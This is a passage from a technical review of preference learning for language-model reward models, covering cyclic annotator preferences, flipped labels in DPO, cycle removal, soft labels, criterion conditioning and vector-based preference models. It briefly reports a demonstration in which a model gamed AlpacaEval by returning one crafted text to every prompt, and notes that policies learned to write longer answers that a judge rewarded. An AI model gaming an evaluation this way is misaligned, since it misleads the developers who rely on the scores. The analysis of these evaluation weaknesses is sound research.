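|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

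Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement based on raw win rates, which were higher with the pairwise model in every round. But the policy trained with that model also wrote longer answers, and its length-controlled win rate was lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, with both exceptions in the first round. The simplest explanation is that the pairwise model trained the policy to write more, which the judge rewarded.

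The training methods also limit what the comparison can show about cycles. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) draws several responses to a prompt and adjusts each one's probability by its average predicted chance of beating the others. General preference optimization (GPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses average log-odds instead. Averaging over equally common responses cancels the cyclic component, just as adding up a response's log-odds did in the decomposition. So if a policy starts out giving A, B and C equally often, GPO makes the same first update with a perfect pairwise model as with the scores from that decomposition. The updates differ only once the policy favours some of the responses, when the pairwise model starts to counteract that imbalance.

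Huang and colleagues compared policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. With preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, the policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores won 40.9% of comparisons after three rounds of SPPO, and the one trained on the pairwise model won 42.1%. Their model, which combines a score with a pairwise component, reached 46.8% with a new training method.

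That method changes the weights of its two parts between rounds, multiplying the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the pairwise part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The pairwise part has no weight in round one and a weight of 0.42 in round three, when the score part has a weight of 1.58. The best policy therefore relied mostly on scores. The pairwise part may also have learned some ordinary ranking information, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the gain is weak evidence that representing cycles helps a policy.

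Both teams used their datasets of known cycles only to test the preference models. They trained their policies on UltraFeedback prompts with preference models fitted to general-purpose data, where nobody knows how many cycles there are. The 100% accuracy on cyclic pairs and the AlpacaEval results therefore come from separate experiments, and neither shows what a policy does after training on a majority cycle.

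AlpacaEval is also an imperfect measure of policy quality. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by returning the same specially crafted text to every prompt.

### Policies trained on flipped labels

More direct evidence comes from experiments that corrupt labels and then measure the policy. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model for summarising Reddit posts and another for helpful dialogue. Each model generated eight responses per prompt, which the team grouped into four pairs. A much larger reward model supplied the correct labels, and the team corrupted between 5% and 50% of them before DPO training. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat the model it started from.

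Each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Policies trained with 45% errors still beat their starting models more than half the time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which flipped labels make the order harder to detect but don't reverse it. By that formula, the number of labels needed is about 6 times the clean-label figure at a 30% flip rate and 100 times at 45%.

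With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%. With unlimited random labels on every pair, the policy would stay at the reference policy and the win rate would be 50%. But each response appeared in only one pair, so no opposite label offset a random one, and DPO moved the policy in arbitrary directions. A stronger KL penalty (higher β) generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. It keeps the policy closer to the reference whether the labels are correct or not, and it can't recover a preference order that the labels no longer contain.

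Luo and colleagues' work on reliability weighting found larger losses at moderate flip rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, some with flipped labels, and compared it with the same model trained on unflipped labels. Its win rate against that model, averaged over three seeds, was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. These win rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because a policy can be clearly worse than one trained on clean labels and still much better than its starting point.

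Label errors tied to an irrelevant feature, such as length, may do more damage than either result suggests. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from a noisy reward model, but they didn't test errors of this kind. Luo and colleagues did, in a simulation with a known true preference. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the direction DPO learned was off by an average of 34 degrees, compared with 22 degrees for random flips and about 9 degrees with correct labels. The simulation used a linear model, so it measures error in the fitted preferences, not the effect on a language model's answers.

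Using reward models as judges also limits these results. Luo and colleagues used a Skywork reward model to compare the policies' answers, and Gao and colleagues used the reward model that had supplied the correct labels. Such a judge can detect whether a policy has drifted from the ranking its scores produce. But because it gives each answer one score, its preferences can't be cyclic.

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on disagreement between real people, using MultiPref's labels from 227 annotators. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to labels that appear wrong. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

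| Base model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.7% | 36.7% | 41.1% |

Ordinary DPO improved both models by 7 to 8 points, so conflicting labels didn't stop the policies from learning. The further gain from weighting is harder to interpret. The method assumes that each pair has one correct label and that annotators differ only in how often they report it. Giving less weight to dissenting annotators could remove mistakes, or it could move the policy toward the majority's taste, which the language-model judge may share.

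## Deleting, averaging or modelling the conflicting labels

A developer who deletes conflicting labels assumes that they are errors. Averaging them makes sense if the split is worth keeping, and giving the reward model more context makes sense if annotators were answering different questions. A model that can represent cycles is worth using only if people's preferences are cyclic. How well each remedy works is therefore evidence about why the labels conflict.

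### Removing the fewest labels

A preference graph has an arrow from each response to every response it beats, and a cycle is a loop of arrows. To clean the graph, a developer deletes the smallest set of arrows that breaks every loop, or the set with the lowest total weight if the arrows carry weights such as vote margins. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set. For any ranking of the responses, deleting the arrows that point from a lower-ranked response to a higher-ranked one breaks every loop, so the task is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels.

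*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five responses. A judge prefers each response to all those later in the alphabet, except that it prefers E to B. A has four wins, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each. The preferences contain two cycles of three responses, B > C > E > B and B > D > E > B. The only preference these cycles share is E over B, and removing it breaks every cycle. Wins minus losses are then 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3 for A to E, which ranks the responses without ties.

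Nobody knows a fast way to find the best set in large graphs, so developers use a greedy shortcut. It puts unbeaten responses first and winless ones last, and otherwise picks the response with the most wins minus losses among those left. It can fail even on this example. After it places A, B and C tie, and picking C gives a ranking that contradicts two judgments instead of one.

Deletion can find errors when there are many responses and they have a true order. If each judgment is independently right with probability p, a serious error appears in roughly p/(1 − p) times as many loops as a correct judgment, or four times as many when p is 80%. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the arrows that Liu and colleagues removed were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows. But the simulations assumed a true order, so every loop had to contain an error.

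With only three responses, there is much less evidence about which label is wrong. The earlier annotator picks the wrong response 10% of the time and labels each pair once. If the labels form a loop and the developer deletes one at random, the deleted label is an error only 37% of the time.

Deletion can also make a Bradley–Terry fit worse. In the earlier unbalanced cycle, the lightest arrow is C over A, with 62% of the labels. Without that pair, the scores match the other two exactly and put A 2.5 above C, which predicts that 92% of annotators prefer A to C. The true figure is 38%, so the fit to all three pairs was closer, at 60%. Deleting the pair is an improvement only if the majority for C over A was a mistake.

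### What cleaning did to judges and policies

Most human preference datasets have one pair of responses per prompt, so they contain no preference loops to remove. The three studies below instead use language models as judges, which can compare every pair cheaply. None of the studies trained a scalar reward model on the cleaned labels.

To train a judge, Yu, Liu and colleagues (*ELSPR*, 2025) had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 language models to the AlpacaEval questions. It compared every pair in both orders, and they treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Within each cyclic cluster, they ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped the labels that disagreed with this ranking, about 20% of the data. This can drop more labels than the minimum needed to remove the cycles. In a loop of three, every answer has one win, so the method treats all three pairs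 as ties and drops all three labels, although dropping one would break the loop.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining labels and tested it on answers from seven other models. The share of answers in cyclic clusters fell from 64.3% with the full training data to 50.5% with the cleaned data. Deleting a random 20% of the labels made almost no difference, so the reduction depended on which labels were deleted. These percentages overstate the number of true cycles, because a cluster can include ties. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three answers count towards the percentage.

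Agreement with human annotators rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. Training a judge on consistent rankings makes it more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues tested four instructions for another judge. The instruction that produced the fewest cycles (2.3% of cases) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one that produced the most (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). They attribute this to ties, since a judge that often calls ties makes fewer judgments that could form a cycle.

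In their main experiment, they trained a policy without a reward model. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger Qwen model compared them. The policy's reward for each response was the number of comparisons it won minus the number it lost, counted after cleaning. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, with the standard deviation over five runs.

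| Reward for the policy | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate, no cleaning | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random arrow removed from cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Conflicting arrows reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Scores fitted to all judgments | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Fewest arrows removed (greedy) | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Cleaning gained 1.3 points over plain win rates, but only 0.4 over the fitted scores, which are computed with the decomposition described earlier, without deleting any labels. When every pair in a group has a winner, the fitted scores are proportional to wins minus losses, and GRPO's rescaling turns them into the same rewards as win rates. The 0.9-point gap between fitted scores and win rates must therefore come from tied judgments or variation between runs, so cleaning's 1.3-point gain is only weak evidence that deleting labels helps.

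Liu and colleagues also compared cleaning with a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, using an 8-billion-parameter policy. The cleaned judgments gave a score of 52.5, and the reward model gave 50.0. But the same judge's win rates gave 51.9 without any cleaning, so most of the 2.5-point advantage did not come from cleaning. It may have come from using a judge with four times as many parameters as the reward model.

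The assumption that conflicts are errors is most plausible when questions have right answers. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three small models compare ten answers to each question. They added up the models' preferences, removed the weakest ones to break cycles, and used the result to select an answer. On five benchmarks, most of them coding, mathematics or other questions with checkable answers, the average score was 54.9 with pooling alone and 56.1 with pooling and cycle removal. Cycle removal raised the score on all five, though the gain on the coding benchmark HumanEval was only two or three problems.

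They also proved that pooling and cleaning recover the true order with high probability given enough judges, if each judge independently reverses each true preference less than half the time. That independence is doubtful for language models, which may all favor long answers. Such a shared bias can produce a consistent ranking, so looking for loops would not reveal it.

### When the deleted labels are real preferences

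In the earlier example of three annotators with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, no annotator makes a mistake. Removing any one arrow breaks the majority cycle and leaves the exact ranking of one annotator. Which annotator's ranking is kept depends on how the software breaks ties.

Dropping whole annotators for inconsistency has a similar risk. Suppose half the annotators prefer a short answer and choose it 95% of the time, while the other half prefer a long answer and choose it only 80% of the time. The short answer gets 57.5% of the labels, for a margin of 0.30. If a developer drops the less consistent half, the short answer gets 95%, for a margin of 2.94. The filter removes some errors, but also everyone who preferred the long answer.

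Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of that person's ratings varied. People whose relative variation was below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest.

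Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so keeping only the more consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much. In simulations with panels of five, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when every panelist came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when every panelist came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts.

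Even the smaller effect is large enough to matter, but we can't tell from the flips which verdicts were right. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because someone who sees a large difference between two privacy prompts will give more varied ratings than someone who rates every privacy prompt 80. The raters scored single prompts rather than choosing between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

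Other evidence from the same paper supports removing some labels. In a second dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. They recommend repeating 5–8% of items to detect such inconsistency. At 50 cents per annotation, repeating 5% of a 10,000-annotation task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats wouldn't detect a person who consistently reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative".

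### Keeping the vote shares

A soft label records the share of votes for each response instead of a single winner, and training uses that share as the target. On a single pair, this gives the same best margin as training on every vote separately. But with separate votes, a pair with five votes counts five times as much as a pair with one, while a soft label usually counts once however many people voted.

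In the earlier cycle with one repeated label, the extra copy was enough to rank A first. With one soft label per pair, all three targets are 100%, so the cycle is balanced and the best-fitting scores are equal. Soft labels therefore remove rankings that come only from uneven numbers of votes. But a pair with a hundred votes counts no more than a pair with one, even though its vote share is far more reliable.

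Shares based on a few votes are also too extreme. If four people vote unanimously, adding half an imaginary vote to each side lowers the target from 100% to 90% (4.5 out of 5), which makes the best margin 2.20 instead of unbounded. The right number of imaginary votes depends on how often people in the wider population disagree, and four votes are too few to estimate that.

Soft labels avoid the false certainty of majority votes, but they don't change what scores can represent. A balanced 75% cycle still gives equal scores, and in the 55–45 example the fit still ranks B above A. Soft labels also don't guarantee a more accurate reward model. In the earlier MultiPref and HelpSteer2 experiments, training on every label gave slightly lower accuracy than training on majority votes.

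### Telling the reward model the context

Averaging works badly when the labels reflect different criteria. In the earlier example of an informative but harmful answer, pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels left a margin close to zero. If the reward model receives the criterion as an input, it can learn a margin of 2.20 for helpfulness and −2.94 for harmlessness. Conditioning on the criterion would also remove the cycles that researchers built from UltraFeedback ratings, because the responses have a consistent ranking on each criterion.

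The training data must include judgments on each criterion for different kinds of prompt, which ordinary data collection often doesn't provide. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on attempts to elicit harmful answers. A reward model trained on these labels can't separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of the kind of prompt.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect using a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added so that every pair was labelled for both criteria. They built training sets of 30,000 examples in which the criterion matched the kind of prompt 50% to 100% of the time. All the reward models received the criterion and used fixed features from Llama-3-8B. The simplest added the criterion to the input, another had a separate output for each criterion, and a third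 added a penalty to discourage its shared layers from encoding the criterion, which could act as a stand-in for the kind of prompt. The table shows accuracy on mismatched test cases, such as helpfulness judgments on harmful prompts.

| Criterion matches prompt in training | Added to input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
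| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the criterion always matched the kind of prompt, as in the original HH-RLHF, every version did little better than chance on mismatched cases. Design made no useful difference until the data included some mismatches. When 10% of the training data was mismatched, the third version had already made over half of its total gain. Accuracy on matched cases fell slightly as the mismatched share rose to half, from 68.4% to 66.3% for the third version.

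Because every version received the criterion, the experiment doesn't show how much conditioning improves on pooling. It also used synthetic labels and a known criterion. Real annotators rarely state why they chose a response, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking for a short reason or inferring the objective from a person's history.

Conditioning also leaves the developer to choose whose score or which criterion the policy should follow when it answers a user. A fixed weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores is still a scalar score, but the developer chooses the weights openly instead of leaving them to the mix of labels.

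### Giving each response a vector

If preferences remain cyclic within a known context, the reward model needs more than one number per response. The General Preference Model by Zhang and colleagues, whose results on artificial cycles appeared earlier, gives each response a vector. In two dimensions, with vectors (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the predicted log-odds that A beats B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

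Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign, so their order doesn't affect which one wins, and a response compared with itself scores zero. The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats B when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A.

A balanced cycle fits if the three vectors point in evenly spaced directions, with A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. Each is then a third of a turn anticlockwise from the response that beats it. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so a 75% cycle, with log-odds of 1.10 on each pair, needs vectors of length 1.13:

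- A = (1.13, 0)
- B = (−0.56, 0.98)
- C = (−0.56, −0.98)

For A over B, the formula gives 1.13 × 0.98 − 0 × (−0.56), or about 1.10, and the other two pairs give the same.

Ordinary scores are the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), and the formula reduces to r_A − r_B, the Bradley–Terry margin. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2K numbers per response are enough for the model to reproduce any set of log-odds among K responses.

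The General Preference Model also needs little computation. For 16 responses, it runs the network 16 times to compute the vectors, and comparing them takes almost no time. A pairwise model that reads both responses together needs a separate run for every pair, which is 120 runs for the same 16 responses.

### Adding a score to the cycle

Two dimensions aren't enough if a fourth response beats all three in the cycle. The other three vectors would have to lie within half a turn anticlockwise of the winner's vector, but vectors within half a turn have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle. This explains why the smallest pairwise model failed on that arrangement in the earlier experiment. Huang and colleagues proved that more dimensions can solve a particular case, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that can't be represented together with a response that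 beats all its members.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model avoids this by adding an ordinary score to the vector comparison:

log-odds of A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic part.

The cyclic part has a fixed maximum size for each prompt, because the model gives all vectors length one and multiplies the result by a scale that depends only on the prompt. Fitting the 75% cycle requires a scale of 1.27. If the cycle's three responses have equal scores and the fourth scores 3 points higher, its log-odds of beating any of them are at least 3 − 1.27 = 1.73, so it wins at least 85% of the time.

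The two parts correspond to the earlier decomposition of log-odds into scores and a cyclic component only if the vectors average to zero. In a trained model, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half as long as a single vector. The vector part had therefore captured some of the ordinary ranking, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

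### What the extra numbers buy

Both teams trained on roughly 80,000 ordinary preference pairs from the Skywork collection. Zhang and colleagues report that, with Gemma-2B-it as the base model, average RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.9% for Bradley–Terry to between 80.3% and 82.3%, depending on the number of dimensions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 90.6% to at most 91.9%. Most of the advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the harder RewardBench 2.

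| Model | Numbers per response | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 2 | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 3 | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 5 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The hybrid model's lead of 0.9 points over Bradley–Terry on Llama is hard to interpret without error bars. Removing the length constraint from the five-number version, which should have made it worse, raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%. Huang and colleagues highlight their model's score on questions with several correct answers, which was 74.5% against 73.5% for Bradley–Terry. Scores in that category differ by multiples of 0.98 points, which implies 102 questions and a lead of one question.

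These benchmarks don't test cyclic preferences. Each question has better and worse answers, so a scalar reward model could get every one right. If vectors help on such questions, it is probably because they make ordinary rankings easier to learn.

More flexible models also learn labelling errors more easily. When the annotator with a 10% error rate produces a loop, on average about 63% of the labels in that loop are correct. A vector model can fit all three labels with near certainty, including the wrong ones. The Bradley–Terry fit ties the three responses, so it loses the information in the correct labels, but it doesn't predict the wrong ones with confidence. With one label per pair, we can't tell from the training data whether the model has learned a real cyclic preference or an error. On Chatbot Arena votes, where far more data is available, flexible models barely improved on plain scores.

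Even a correctly learned cycle doesn't determine which response the system should give. Ranking responses by average win rate turns a balanced cycle back into a three-way tie, and the Nash equilibrium is a random choice among the three. The vectors do distinguish people who don't care from people with cyclic preferences, which equal scores can't do. A chatbot could use this distinction by asking the user which criterion matters most, and the answer might supply the context that removes the cycle.
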